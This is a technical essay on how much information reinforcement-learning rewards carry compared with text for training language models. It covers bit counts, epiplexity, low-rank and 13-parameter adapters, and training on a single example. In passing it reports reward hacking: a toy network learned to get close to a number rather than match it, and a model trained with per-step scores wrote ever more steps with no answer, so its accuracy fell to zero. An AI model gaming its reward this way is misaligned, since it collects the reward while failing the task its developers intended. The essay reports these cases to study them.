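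Readers answered that scaling laws describe how a model's loss or error falls, and don't imply that every tenfold rise in the pass rate takes the same amount of training. One suggested plotting the error rate on a logarithmic scale instead. Going from 0% to 90% correct then covers the same distance on the axis as going from 90% to 99%, or from 99% to 99.9%, and the low pass rates that dominate Patel's graph shrink to a small part of it. A pass-or-fail reward still carries little information at very high pass rates, with an entropy of only 0.011 bits at 99.9% correct.

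Scaling laws for the loss don't support Patel's axis either. In his one-token example the loss is log2(1/p). Scaling laws are usually power laws, in which each halving of the loss requires several times as much computation as the one before. If it requires ten times as much, a model that has reached a loss of 16.6 bits, or a pass rate of 1/100,000, would need nine times the computation it has already used to reach a pass rate of about 1/300, and another 90 times that original amount to reach about 1/18. Most of the computation would then be used at the higher pass rates, where rewards carry more information.

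How reinforcement learning improves with computation is less certain than how pretraining does, so neither axis shows how much of training falls in the useful range. Patel's point holds in a weaker form. On hard tasks, a model's pass rate may stay close to zero for much of its training, and rewards provide very little information until that rate rises.

### A ceiling, and what it leaves out

All these figures are upper limits on the information delivered, as Ord notes. He adds that a model may not learn everything it receives. The limit is probably looser for text, because text is partly random, like LeCun's video frames. In Patel's example, a sentence begins "Bob's favorite color is", and learning which colour the writer chose won't help a model predict another Bob's favourite. Late in pretraining, a growing share of the remaining surprisal comes from such unpredictable details. Both Ord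 and Patel concede that the bits in a reward may be more valuable than those in text.

A small amount of information can produce a large improvement. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) proves that choosing one of N trained models by its test results conveys at most log2(N) bits, so choosing among eight conveys at most 3. Yet one bit is enough to choose a perfect model over a poor one. Partly because information and improvement can differ in this way, *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) accepts the count of bits per sample but finds that it fails to predict how fast reinforcement learning works in practice.

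Rewards can also have more than two values. If a program has to pass ten tests and the reward is the number it passes, there are eleven possible scores and the limit rises to log2(11), or about 3.5 bits. A reward stored as a 32-bit number could in theory carry 32 bits, but Ord doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful ones. Even 32 bits spread over 10,000 tokens would be 0.0032 bits per token, about a thousandth of his figure for pretraining. Closing the gap would take feedback at many points within each attempt.

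Counting one bit per rollout can also overestimate the information in the rewards, because several rollouts of one prompt may repeat the same information. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026) treats every reward as new information and counts k · H(R) bits for k rollouts, where H(R) is the entropy of one reward. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a maths problem with a single correct answer, and four end in 12, three in 15 and one in 20. Once the checker has accepted or rejected one 12, the results for the other three are certain. Either 12, 15 or 20 is right, or all of them are wrong, so there are four possible outcomes and the eight rewards carry at most log2(4), or 2 bits, about the right answer.

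If a group of attempts produces M different final answers, the reward can provide at most log2(M + 1) bits. Since k attempts can't produce more than k different answers, a group of eight provides at most 3.2 bits and a group of 32 at most 5.

Thinking Machines trained a model on about 10,000 maths problems with 32 attempts at each, and counted one bit per attempt, for a total of about 320,000 bits. If each problem has one correct answer and the reward depends only on that answer, the total is at most about 50,000 bits. This lower limit doesn't apply to most programming tasks, where many different programs can pass the same tests and knowing whether one passes doesn't determine whether the others do.

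### Small experiments

The blog post *Empirically Validating the Information-Theoretic Gap Between SL and RL* tested the count on a very simple task. A small neural network receives the same input every time and has to memorise one random number between 1 and N. In one version, the network is trained on the number itself. In another, it guesses and learns only whether it was right. In a third, it receives a reward that rises as its guess gets closer to the number.

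| Size of range N | Shown the number | Told right or wrong | Rewarded for closeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 episodes | 19 episodes | 7,004 episodes |
| 100 | 2 episodes | 129 episodes | Not learned in 10,000 |
| 500 | 2 episodes | 599 episodes | Not learned in 10,000 |

The post presents the results as confirming that a label carries log2(N) bits and a reward 1 bit. For N = 100, that would be a ratio of 6.6, but the network needed about 65 times as many episodes with rewards as with labels. The entropy of the reward for a guess among 100 equally likely numbers is only 0.081 bits, which gives a ratio of 6.6/0.081, or 82, much closer to the measured one. A full bit per guess would require a different kind of feedback, such as "too high" or "too low", which lets a player find a number between 1 and 100 in at most seven guesses.

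Guessing at random, with no memory of earlier guesses, takes N attempts on average to hit the number. The network needed more than N episodes at all three sizes, perhaps because it took some further episodes to learn the number after first hitting it. The post nevertheless concludes that the network did slightly better than random search, because the number of episodes grew a little more slowly than N.

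The closeness reward provides more bits than a verdict of right or wrong, but it produced by far the worst results. The post attributes this to reward hacking, in which a system collects reward without doing the intended task. Here the network apparently learned to get near the number instead of matching it. So even on this simple task, more bits per attempt did not lead to faster learning.

The experiment is very weak evidence about language models. A random number has no structure to discover, so every bit of the label counts towards success, and learning from the label was bound to work better than learning from reward. The post reports ten runs per condition and 60 in total, but its table lists nine conditions, which would need 90 runs. Its author also tried the task on a language model, but only 3 of 120 runs succeeded, none of them supervised. The author blames the settings, including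 a low learning rate and too few episodes, and draws no conclusion from that part.

*Does LoRA Rank Requirement Scale with Reward Density?* (Gernitis, 2026), a student project at Stanford, came closer to real practice. Gernitis trained a language model of 1.7 billion parameters on maths problems with three kinds of reward. The first was pass-or-fail for the final answer, the second scored each step of the reasoning using a model trained to judge steps, and the densest scored every token by how much more probable it was under a stronger model. If the number of bits governed how much a model has to store, denser rewards should have required more trainable parameters. Gernitis therefore varied the size of a LoRA adapter, a small set of added parameters that is trained while the original model stays fixed. With each reward, the smallest adapter did as well as training the whole model, within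 the noise.

The sparsest reward, pass or fail, also produced the best model, raising accuracy from about 37.5% to 52%. A score for every token raised it to 43%. With a score for every step, accuracy peaked at 48% and then fell to zero as the model learned to write more and more steps without giving an answer.

These results come from one small model and 100 test problems, so differences of a few points between adapters mean little. The experiment also can't isolate the effect of the number of bits, because only the pass-or-fail reward depended on the correct answer, while the other two depended on another model's judgement. Still, the amount of feedback was tiny. Each run had 100 steps with 16 attempts per step, so the pass-or-fail reward provided at most 1,600 bits, about as many as 530 tokens of text at Ord's figure of 3 bits per token.

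## Why a bit of reward may be worth more than a bit of text or of a pixel

The few rewards in Gernitis's experiment made a model clearly better at maths, while a random page of text with as many bits would be very unlikely to do the same. Defenders of reinforcement learning conclude that a bit of reward can be worth far more than a bit of text. They reason as follows:

1. Most of the bits in text or video have no bearing on the task the developer cares about.
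2. The bits in a reward do.
3. A pretrained model is only a few bits away from the behaviour the developer wants.
4. So a few bits of reward can be enough.

This is compatible with the counts by Ord and Patel, because it concerns the value of each bit rather than the number of bits.

### Bits that have no bearing on the task

Patel's sentence "Bob's favorite color is" shows how text can carry useless bits. To predict the next word, a model has to learn that a colour comes next and which colours people tend to name, and it can reuse that knowledge elsewhere. If eight colours are still equally likely, the next word carries 3 bits, and those bits concern only this Bob.

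Video contains far more unpredictable detail than text. A colour frame of 256 by 256 pixels consists of 196,608 numbers. If camera noise makes the last binary digit of each number random, video at 25 frames a second contains about 4.9 million bits per second that no learner can predict. LeCun's figure for prediction was millions of bits per sample, so noise alone could account for it. He had already called these bits unreliable, and he later argued against predicting pixels. The systems he proposed predict an abstract representation of the missing part, which can leave out unpredictable details. LeCun therefore agrees that most of the bits in a video are useless.

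Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, proposed a way to measure how much of a dataset is structure that a learner can extract. They imagine sending the data in two parts. The sender first transmits a program P that assigns probabilities to possible data, and then the data X, in a code based on those probabilities. The total length in bits is

|P| + the average of log2(1/P(X))

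where |P| is the length of the program. Of all the programs that run within a fixed time limit, Finzi and colleagues take the one with the smallest total. They call the length of that program the epiplexity of the data. The other term is the time-bounded entropy, the part that remains random for a learner with that much computing time. A million coin tosses have an entropy of about a million bits and almost no epiplexity, because a very short program can give every sequence the same probability. A million alternating zeros and ones have almost none of either.

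Nobody can search through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues trained neural networks and estimated the program's length from the course of the training. The simpler of their two methods takes the area between the loss curve and the final loss, which is the total number of bits by which the loss exceeded its final value during training. They compared web text, chess games and small images, using models of up to 160 million parameters. The text had the most epiplexity. The images had the least, although they carried the most information in total, because over 99% of that information was random. Text also came first in estimates for a trillion tokens of each kind of data. Epiplexity rose considerably when the image tokens represented larger patterns instead of pixels, which fits LeCun's advice.

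Even for text, epiplexity was a tiny fraction of the total information, but that fraction can still exceed what a reward supplies. If only 1% of Ord's 3 bits per token were structure, text would supply 0.03 bits of structure per token, which is 300 times as much as a one-bit reward supplies per token after a rollout of 10,000 tokens. The randomness in text is therefore not enough by itself to make reward the richer source of useful information per token. Most of the structure would also have to be irrelevant to the task, and epiplexity doesn't measure relevance, as Finzi and colleagues point out.

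Most of the information in text is probably irrelevant to a narrow task, but more of it matters as the number of tasks grows. A model that reads travel guides learns real patterns about cities and hotels, and gets no better at integrals. Those patterns do matter to a developer who wants one model to plan trips, explain contracts and solve integrals.

### Shannon information, usable information and value

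Shannon's measure also doesn't account for the computation needed to extract information. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give the example of encrypted messages intercepted from an opponent. If a message states whether the opponent will attack, and both possibilities are equally likely, it carries 1 bit about the attack in Shannon's terms, because a reader with unlimited computing time could break the code. But a reader who can't break the code can predict the attack no better than chance.

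Xu and colleagues define usable information, which they call V-information, as

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

Here V is the set of predictors available to the learner. H_V(Y) is the lowest average surprisal any of them can achieve when predicting Y without X, and H_V(Y | X) is the lowest with X. For the reader who can't break the code, both terms are 1 bit, so the message contains no usable information about the attack. Decrypting it raises the usable information to 1 bit. Computation can therefore create usable information, although it can't create Shannon information. The two measures agree if V contains every possible predictor.

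A maths problem resembles the encrypted message because its wording already determines the correct answer. A checker's verdict would therefore give no information to a reasoner with unlimited computing time, only to a learner that can't reliably solve the problem. Finzi and colleagues give AlphaZero as a similar case. The rules of a board game and the training algorithm are both short, so by the classical measures AlphaZero learned almost nothing from playing against itself, yet it reached a superhuman level.

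The same argument suggests that a model may gain more from a rollout than the one bit of reward at its end. A successful rollout can contain thousands of tokens of reasoning that the model rarely gets right, and the update makes that reasoning more likely. Only the reward is new information in Shannon's sense, because the model wrote the text itself, but the computation that produced the text may have created usable information. This argument is by analogy, and neither paper measures how much a rollout adds.

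A learner may also fail to use information that it could use in principle. In *Verification with Transfer*, Yueksel (2026) gave a small transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, bits that helped to determine an answer. With a fixed training budget in each case, the transformer used all the bits when the hidden state behind the answer had 5 binary dimensions, but none when it had 11.

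Even the order of the data matters. Finzi and colleagues trained models on chess games with either the moves or the resulting position written first. Shannon's measure gives the same total for both orders. But a model given the position first has to infer the moves that led to it, and the training data had higher epiplexity in this order. After further training, the two models did equally well on chess puzzles, but the one trained with the position first was clearly better at judging which side had the advantage.

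None of these measures shows what a bit is worth. The value of information for a decision is how much learning it raises the expected payoff of the best choice. Suppose a model can use two methods on a type of problem, one that works 90% of the time and one that works 10%. With no information about which is better, it picks at random and succeeds half the time. One bit that identifies the better method raises its success rate to 90%, so that bit is worth 40 percentage points. A bit about Bob's favourite colour is worth nothing here, however easy it is to read. Yueksel notes that no single number, including Shannon's, ranks sources of information for every task. The relative value of a bit of reward and a bit of text therefore depends on the task.

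### A signal aimed at the task

A common argument for reward is that reinforcement learning can work quickly because all of its few bits are signal. Next-token training corrects the model at every token, and most of the corrections concern wording, style and incidental facts, which are mostly noise for a developer who wants a higher maths score. A pass-or-fail reward provides only one number per rollout, but that number measures what the developer wants to raise.

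That is true only of the average update. The average policy gradient is the gradient of the pass rate, but developers estimate it from a limited number of rollouts. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, has complained that reinforcement learning spreads one score from the end of a long piece of work over every step, including the mistakes.

As an extreme example, suppose a rollout has 10,000 tokens and only one of them decides whether it succeeds. The update also changes the probabilities of the other 9,999. If the gradients of all the tokens are about equally long and point in unrelated directions, those of the 9,999 add up to a noise vector about 100 times as long as the decisive token's gradient, since √9,999 is about 100. The irrelevant tokens turn up about equally often in successes and failures, so their contributions cancel over many rollouts. But averaging over N rollouts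 reduces the noise only by a factor of √N, so it would take around 10,000 rollouts to make the noise as small as the decisive token's contribution.

Averaging also answers part of Karpathy's complaint. A wrong calculation is reinforced whenever the model recovers from it, but if it makes success less likely, it appears more often in failures and is discouraged overall. Spreading the score over every token therefore slows learning but doesn't push it in the wrong direction. The gradient from text is less noisy, but it points towards better prediction rather than higher reward, however much text the model trains on.

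A reward has this advantage only if it measures the right thing. Random errors do limited damage, because the developer can make up for them with more attempts. If a checker's verdict is randomly wrong one time in ten, it conveys at most 0.53 bits instead of 1. Systematic errors don't cancel out over more attempts, which is how Gernitis's reward for each step of the reasoning drove accuracy down to zero.

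Irrelevant bits in supervised data can also do harm, as a small experiment in *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) found. A network was trained to recognise handwritten digits and items of clothing, then trained further on the digits alone, with any even digit accepted as the answer for an even digit and any odd digit for an odd one. Naming one of ten digits takes log2(10), or 3.3 bits, but only 1 of those bits concerns whether the digit is even. The supervised version used one arbitrary choice of labels from the acceptable answers, while the reward depended only on whether the answer was even or odd. At the same accuracy on the new task, the network trained by reward had forgotten less about clothing.

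Shenfeld and colleagues then calculated which correct labels would change the network's answers least. Supervised training on those labels preserved even more of its old knowledge than reinforcement learning did. Reinforcement learning therefore had an advantage because the reward imposed no irrelevant requirements. A developer who knows which requirements are irrelevant can leave them out of supervised data too, but they are much harder to identify for a language model than for a task with ten digits.

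### Training on a model's own successes

One argument for the signal-to-noise account is that fine-tuning a model on its own successful rollouts supposedly works worse than a policy gradient. Such fine-tuning uses the next-token loss, which corrects every token. By this argument, it should work much better if the number of bits per token mattered most.

Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, compared the two directly. In each round, the model made four attempts at each of 1,024 maths problems. A method called RAFT fine-tuned the model only on the correct attempts, while plain policy gradient and GRPO also used the failures. RAFT++ adds two corrections to RAFT that GRPO also has. It reweights tokens to account for changes in the model since it wrote them, and it caps large updates. The table gives average accuracy on three maths benchmarks, in percent.

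| Method | Trains on failures | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | – | 23.6 | 13.1 |
| RAFT | No | 52.3 | 25.9 |
| RAFT++ | No | 56.1 | 27.6 |
| Plain policy gradient | Yes | 53.9 | 24.2 |
| GRPO | Yes | 56.3 | 28.4 |

RAFT achieved 88% of GRPO's gain on the larger model and 84% on the smaller one, and RAFT++ achieved 99% and 95%. On the smaller model, even RAFT did better than the plain policy gradient. Fine-tuning on successes did worse than GRPO in these runs, but the gap is far too small to support the claim that irrelevant tokens drown out the signal in fine-tuning.

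The remaining difference seems to come from the failures. RAFT++ learned faster than GRPO for roughly the first 100 rounds, then slowed down after the entropy of its answers had dropped sharply, meaning the model was trying fewer different approaches. Xiong and colleagues conclude that training on failures keeps the model exploring. But failures could also do damage. The plain policy gradient scored attempts as +1 or −1 without subtracting the average, so when all four attempts at a problem failed, it made all four less likely. Dropping those problems improved this method more than any other change the researchers tested. They suggest that a wrong final answer may be too coarse a reason to treat a whole attempt as a bad example.

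The near-tie has a mathematical explanation. Let p be the pass rate on a prompt and R the reward, 1 or 0. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contains a proof that links the two methods:

Average over all rollouts of R · ∇ log π = ∇p

Average over successful rollouts of ∇ log π = ∇p / p = ∇ log p

The upper line is the policy gradient, and the lower one is fine-tuning on the model's own successes. For a single prompt, the two updates point in the same direction on average and differ only in length, so irrelevant tokens would swamp the signal in both or in neither. The proof assumes that the current model wrote the rollouts, so the equivalence no longer holds if a developer collects successes once and trains on them for a long time.

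Counting bits correctly also predicts a close result between fine-tuning on a model's own successes and the policy gradient. An expert's solution contains outside information at every token because someone else wrote it. A model's own solution contains only information that was already in the model, plus the verdict that the solution was correct. Fine-tuning on successes therefore gets no more outside information than the policy gradient does, even though it corrects every token. A test of the value of bits would compare reward with an expert's text, as Woodward and colleagues' physics experiment did. In that experiment, training on reward gave the better result with far fewer bits.

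The factor 1/p still matters when a developer trains on many prompts. Compared with the plain policy gradient, it multiplies the weight of a prompt with a 1% pass rate by 50 relative to one with a 50% pass rate. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* reports a test on ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into categories, in which an image classifier learned either from the correct labels or only from whether its guesses were right. The plain policy gradient hardly improved the classifier, even with a very large number of guesses per image. A method with weights close to 1/p did nearly as well as training on the labels once it had enough guesses. Both methods used the same kind of feedback, so the difference came from how they weighted it. In practice, the method with weights close to 1/p also subtracts an average over all the guesses to reduce noise, so it doesn't learn purely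 from successes.

The same method matched or beat GRPO on four maths benchmarks, with models of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. How much a model learns from a bit of reward therefore depends partly on the training method, and a model can learn more from a reward than it does with GRPO.

### The distance to the wanted behaviour

We can make exact the claim that a pretrained model is only a few bits from the wanted behaviour. Suppose the pretrained model π answers a prompt correctly with probability p. Let q be the same model restricted to correct answers, with the probability of every wrong answer set to zero and the probability of every correct one divided by p so that the total is 1 again.

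The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far q is from π. It is the average of log2(q(y)/π(y)) over answers y that q generates. Every such answer is correct, and its probability has gone up by a factor of exactly 1/p, so

D(q ‖ π) = log2(1/p)

No other model that always succeeds on the prompt is closer to π by this measure. At a pass rate of 1/64, the distance is 6 bits. By comparison, an expert's 1,000-token solution carries about 3,000 bits at Ord's rate. Nearly all of those bits would specify one particular way of writing a correct answer.

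Partial success costs even less. Raising the pass rate from p to r takes at least

r · log2(r/p) + (1 − r) · log2((1 − r)/(1 − p))

bits. Going from 1/64 to 1/2 takes only 2 of the 6 bits, and the other 4 are the price of going from succeeding half the time to succeeding every time.

Reinforcement learning tends to find solutions close to the original model. Shenfeld and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on maths, science questions and tool use. At similar accuracy on the new task, reinforcement learning moved the model less than supervised fine-tuning did. Training only on the model's own successes also moved it less than training on outside answers. They argue this is because a model learning from its own rollouts can only shift probability among answers it already gives with some frequency. Their figures don't correspond to log2(1/p), because they measured the divergence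 in the opposite direction, from the original model to the trained one.

The search can be long even when the distance is small, because the distance grows with the logarithm of 1/p, while the average number of attempts per success grows with 1/p. The last column below assumes 10,000 tokens per attempt.

| Pass rate | Distance in bits | Attempts per success | Tokens per success |
|---|---|---|---|
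| 1/8 | 3 | 8 | 80,000 |
| 1/64 | 6 | 64 | 640,000 |
| 1/1,000,000 | 20 | 1,000,000 | 10 billion |

When the pass rate falls from 1/64 to one in a million, the distance a little more than triples, but the search takes over 15,000 times as long. Training in groups has the same problem. For the 1/p-weighted method with N rollouts per prompt, *SERA* (2026) gives the average update as the gradient of log p multiplied by 1 − (1 − p)^(N−1). With 16 rollouts, the average update is about 21% of that gradient at a pass rate of 1/64, and 0.0015% at one in a million.

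The distance is also for a single prompt, and the total across prompts depends on how much they have in common. Suppose a model knows eight methods for a type of problem, uses each equally often, and only one works. It is 3 bits from perfect on every prompt, but the same 3 bits fix all of them. A learner that tried the methods in turn and remembered the results would need at most seven verdicts, because if seven methods fail, the eighth must be right. If 10,000 prompts each had their own unrelated answer among eight, the total would be 30,000 bits. Models can improve at maths when training adjusts only 13 parameters, so maths problems probably have a good deal in common.

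Learning a language from verdicts alone is at the other extreme. A model that picks tokens at random, as in the boiling water example, would almost never write a sentence worth rewarding. Easier exercises could raise the pass rate, but the model would still have too much to learn. By Allen-Zhu and Li's measure, a model with a billion parameters can store about 2 billion bits. Filling it from verdicts would take at least 2 billion attempts, even if each had a 50% chance of success.

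When a model starts far from the wanted behaviour, a relevant bit of text can be worth vastly more than a bit of reward. Yueksel proves that when all answers of k bits are equally likely, a learner needs up to 2^k − 1 verdicts to be certain of finding the right one. For a 20-bit answer, that is 1,048,575 verdicts. If another source, such as text, supplies 10 well-chosen bits of the answer, 1,023 verdicts are enough. The first of those 10 bits alone reduces the number needed by more than half a million.

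### When the exchange rate is high and when it collapses

In the problem with eight methods, an expert's 1,000-token solution contains about 3,000 bits, but only 3 are needed to identify the method that works. In that sense, one bit of reward is worth a thousand bits of text. But a learner that recognised the method could get all 3 bits from a single solution, whereas testing the methods could take seven attempts of similar length. Reward can therefore be worth more per bit without teaching more per token, which is what Ord compared. Reward saves money when no expert solution is available, or when the model copies the expert's style without learning the method, as Cheng and colleagues' student model partly did.

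The rate falls sharply as the pass rate approaches zero, because nearly every verdict is then a failure the model could have predicted. It also falls when the problems have nothing in common, because each bit then improves only one answer. It can become negative if the reward measures the wrong thing.

Comparing a reward with average text is also somewhat unfair to text, because developers choose the task and the checker for a reward but don't choose each sentence of the pretraining data. A sentence of a few tokens that states which of the eight methods works would teach the model as much as the rewards do. Less precise selection can also make a bit of text worth more. Finzi and colleagues re-examined an experiment in which models of 1.3 billion parameters trained on text chosen from the sources where their loss was falling fastest. These models did better on seven tasks than models trained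 on the usual mixture, and Finzi and colleagues estimated that the selected text had higher epiplexity.

The relative value of a bit of reward and a bit of text also changes during training. If the pass rate is one in a million, text that raises it to 1/64 supplies 14 of the 20 bits between that rate and certain success, and cuts the average number of attempts per success from a million to 64. Rewards can then supply the last 6 bits in a reasonable number of attempts. Without the text, the same rewards would have been almost worthless.

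## How small a change reward training needs

If a pretrained model is only a few bits away from the behaviour a developer wants, reward training should succeed even when it can change very little of the model. Researchers have tested this by cutting the number of trainable parameters, the number of problems and even the information in the rewards. The results are often close to those of ordinary training, for which there are three possible explanations:

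- **Little is delivered.** The rewards carry so few bits that a small set of parameters can store them all.
- **Little is needed.** A short message can turn the base model (the model as it stands before reinforcement learning) into one that does the task. The message has to be right, and the rewards supply it.
- **The base model had almost everything.** It needs only a push towards habits it already has, and the push needs hardly any information about which answers are correct.

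More than one of these explanations can be true of the same experiment, but they predict different results when a researcher changes the rewards, the trainable parameters or the base model.

### Adapters of rank 1

A language model keeps most of its parameters in large tables of numbers called weight matrices. Full training adjusts every number in them. A LoRA adapter leaves a weight matrix W fixed and adds a product of two much smaller matrices:

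W′ = W + (α/r) · B · A

Here α is a constant and r is the rank. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, then B is 4,096 by r and A is r by 4,096. At rank 1, B and A together have 8,192 trainable numbers, compared with 16.8 million in W. Their product still changes almost every entry of W, but a rank-1 adapter can only shift the matrix's output along one fixed direction, by an amount that depends on the input.

Thinking Machines compared such adapters with full training on the base version of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, using GSM8K (school-level word problems) and MATH (harder competition problems). The team avoided Alibaba's Qwen models for this test because their pretraining included data chosen to improve their maths, which makes it hard to see what reinforcement learning adds. With the best learning rate for each, a rank-1 adapter reached the same peak accuracy as full training, within the noise. In a larger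 experiment with a Qwen model, adapters of different ranks and full training had almost identical learning curves. *Tina* reports a similar result for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, where adapters were competitive with fully trained models built on the same base.

Thinking Machines had expected this because rewards carry little information. It counts one bit per attempt, so the rewards in its MATH run carried at most 320,000 bits. A rank-1 adapter on this model has about 3 million parameters. At Allen-Zhu and Li's figure of 2 bits per parameter, it could store 6 million bits, about 19 times as many as the rewards could supply. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero by reinforcement learning without supervised fine-tuning first. The training ran for 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 attempts per question. That comes to 5.3 million attempts and at most 5.3 million bits, and Thinking Machines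 predicts that a low-rank adapter could reproduce the result.

Supervised fine-tuning differed from reward training in the way the bit count predicts. On large sets of example answers, low-rank adapters kept up with full training at first and then fell behind, apparently because they had run out of capacity. But testing an adapter with 19 times the necessary capacity can't establish how much the task requires. That would take a test with an adapter too small to store the information the rewards provide.

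### Thirteen parameters

*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* introduced such an adapter, called TinyLoRA. The method first applies singular value decomposition, which writes a weight matrix as a sum of simple patterns in order of strength, and keeps the two strongest. It then generates fixed random matrices that mix these patterns. Training decides only how much of each mixture to add:

W′ = W + U Σ (v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + …) Vᵀ

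U, Σ and V hold the patterns from the model's own weights, and each P is a fixed random matrix. Training changes only the numbers v₁, v₂ and so on. Many weight matrices can share the same numbers, so the whole adapter can have 13 parameters, or even one.

The main experiment used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a version of Qwen already fine-tuned to follow instructions. Training a 13-parameter adapter with GRPO on GSM8K raised the model's accuracy from 76% to 91%, while supervised fine-tuning of an adapter the same size raised it to 83%. With 120 parameters, GRPO reached 95% and supervised fine-tuning reached 84%. Supervised fine-tuning worked best with at least a million parameters.

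The reward run went through 7,500 problems three times with four attempts each time, so it produced 90,000 rewards, which carry at most 90,000 bits of information. Since each problem has one correct answer, its 12 attempts can reveal at most log2(13), or 3.7 bits, about that answer, which lowers the limit to about 28,000 bits. The adapter stores 13 numbers of 16 bits each, so the model kept at most 208 bits of that information, the size of 26 characters of plain text.

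This is direct evidence that reward training needs only a small change to the model. The 208 bits are too few to contain arithmetic or English. They work only with this particular model, because the patterns they adjust come from its own weights. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* suggests that the model already had the knowledge and only had to change its style, for instance towards longer answers.

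The size of the improvement from the 13 parameters is less certain. In the paper's main table, the same untrained model scores 88.2% on GSM8K, not 76%. The table covers a separate set of runs, with training on 8,523 harder problems.

| Trainable parameters | GSM8K | Average of six maths benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.2% | 40.3% |
| 13 | 91.8% | 50.1% |
| 196 | 92.2% | 53.2% |
| 100,352 | 92.8% | 54.6% |
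| All 7.6 billion | 91.7% | 55.2% |

If the untrained model's score is taken as 88.2%, the gain on GSM8K is about 3 points instead of 15, and supervised fine-tuning with 13 parameters made the model worse. The 76% starting score may be a mistake, since the table lists 76.0% for the smaller 3-billion-parameter model. It may also reflect a different prompt or answer format. The table's figures for untrained and fully trained models come from another research group, and elsewhere the paper implies that the 3-billion-parameter model started below 60%, not at 76%. If the format explains the difference, much of the 15-point gain may have come from learning to present answers as the checker expects, because the untrained model already scored 88% with another set-up.

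The harder benchmarks leave more room for improvement. On these, training 13 parameters in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct produced an average of about two-thirds of the gain from full training, and training 196 produced 87%. But this model was a favourable case. Training 196 parameters in the specialised model Qwen2.5-Math-7B produced only 29% of the gain from full training. Llama barely improved with fewer than five parameters and needed about 500 to reach 85% on GSM8K. Qwen models generally needed about a tenth as many parameters as Llama models for the same performance, possibly because Qwen's pretraining data included similar problems.

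### Denser signals in small adapters

If small adapters are enough because rewards carry little information, denser rewards should require larger adapters. Gernitis saw no sign of this. With a score for every token, accuracy was 42.7% with a rank-1 adapter and 42.0% when all the weights were trained. Gernitis concluded that the dynamics of training, not the amount of information, determine how large an adapter has to be.

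That conclusion goes too far, because a rank-1 adapter is not very small. Gernitis estimates that it has between 0.01% and 0.1% as many parameters as the whole model, which is 170,000 to 1.7 million here. The pass-or-fail rewards carried at most 1,600 bits, far less than the adapter could store. It may even have had room for the information from rewards given for every token.

Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) came closer to a real test in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, using TinyLoRA adapters with 3,984 parameters on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. They first used reinforcement learning to train a teacher model with a much larger adapter. A student with a TinyLoRA adapter then generated its own attempts, and training compared each token with the teacher's probabilities, a method called on-policy distillation. After the same number of steps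 on maths problems, this student earned about 10% more reward than one of the same size trained directly on pass-or-fail rewards.

The much denser signal from on-policy distillation did not need a larger adapter, and it got better results with a small one. This is evidence against the idea that small adapters work only because rewards carry little information. It also suggests another reason why supervised fine-tuning did poorly with 13 parameters. Other people wrote the worked solutions, so the adapter may have had to use its few bits to learn their wording, whereas on-policy distillation corrects text that the student wrote itself.

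### What a short message guarantees

A small adapter also makes it possible to prove something about problems the model has never seen. An adapter described by C bits is one of at most 2^C possible adapters. If there are few candidates and many training problems, it is unlikely that any candidate does well on those problems by luck. Zhu and colleagues proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, accuracy on new problems of the same kind is no lower than accuracy on the training problems minus

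(1 + 1/√n) · √[(C ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln(2/δ)) / 2m]

where m is the number of training problems and n is the number of attempts at each when measuring accuracy. In maths they had 456,285 problems, 64 attempts at each and an adapter that they compressed to 7,726 bits. With δ at 5%, the formula subtracts 8.6 percentage points. Zhu and colleagues measured training accuracy on a sample of the problems, which costs another 2.2 points. For an adapter of 3 million bits, the formula would subtract about 170 points and guarantee nothing.

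The compressed adapters took up between 3,426 and 7,987 bits and kept 84% to 97% of their teachers' accuracy in maths, programming, general knowledge and database queries. Their guaranteed accuracy was 9 to 51 percentage points above the base model's measured accuracy, so memorising the training problems can't explain the gains.

The guarantee covers learning the output format as well as learning to reason. The base model scored only about 5% on database queries, the task with the strictest format, and some of the large gain probably came from learning to put the query between the required markers. The proof requires that the base model not depend on the training problems, so the guarantee doesn't hold if the pretraining data included them.

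The adapters for programming and general knowledge took the fewest bits because over 80% of their numbers settled at a single value close to zero. A similar pattern may occur when training can adjust every parameter. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* cites 2025 work by Mukherjee and colleagues, which found that reinforcement learning makes small, relatively sparse changes to a model. A sparse change leaves most parameters as they were, so it is small in a different way from a rank-1 adapter, which shifts nearly all the entries of a matrix in a coordinated way.

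### Training on one example

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, reduced the data instead of the adapter. In each run, they trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on a single maths problem. One problem raised its accuracy on MATH-500, a test of 500 problems from MATH, from 36.0% to 73.6%. Training on a set of 1,209 problems that included this one gave the same score. A problem about wind pressure on a sail also worked well on its own.

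The wind speed in the sail problem is the cube root of 2,048, or about 12.7, but the dataset lists 12.8 as the correct answer. Before training, the model usually got everything right up to the cube root. It answered 12.7 in 57.8% of its attempts and 12.8 in 6.3%. Learning that the checker accepts 12.8 provides log2(1/0.063), or 4 bits. With 1,024 attempts per training step, the run collected over a million rewards, but they all concerned the same answer. Apart from those 4 bits, the rewards could teach the model only which answer format the checker accepts.

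Four bits about a slightly wrong answer can't teach a model to solve more than a hundred other problems. The model must already have had most of what it needed, and much of the change may have been in how it presented its answers. Wang and colleagues found that for some examples the gain came mainly from correcting the format of the model's answers, which also explained a large part of the gain from the full dataset. They also trained the model without reward, using only a term that encourages more varied output. This raised accuracy on MATH-500 by 27.4 points, nearly three-quarters of the rise from 36.0% to 73.6% that reward training produced.

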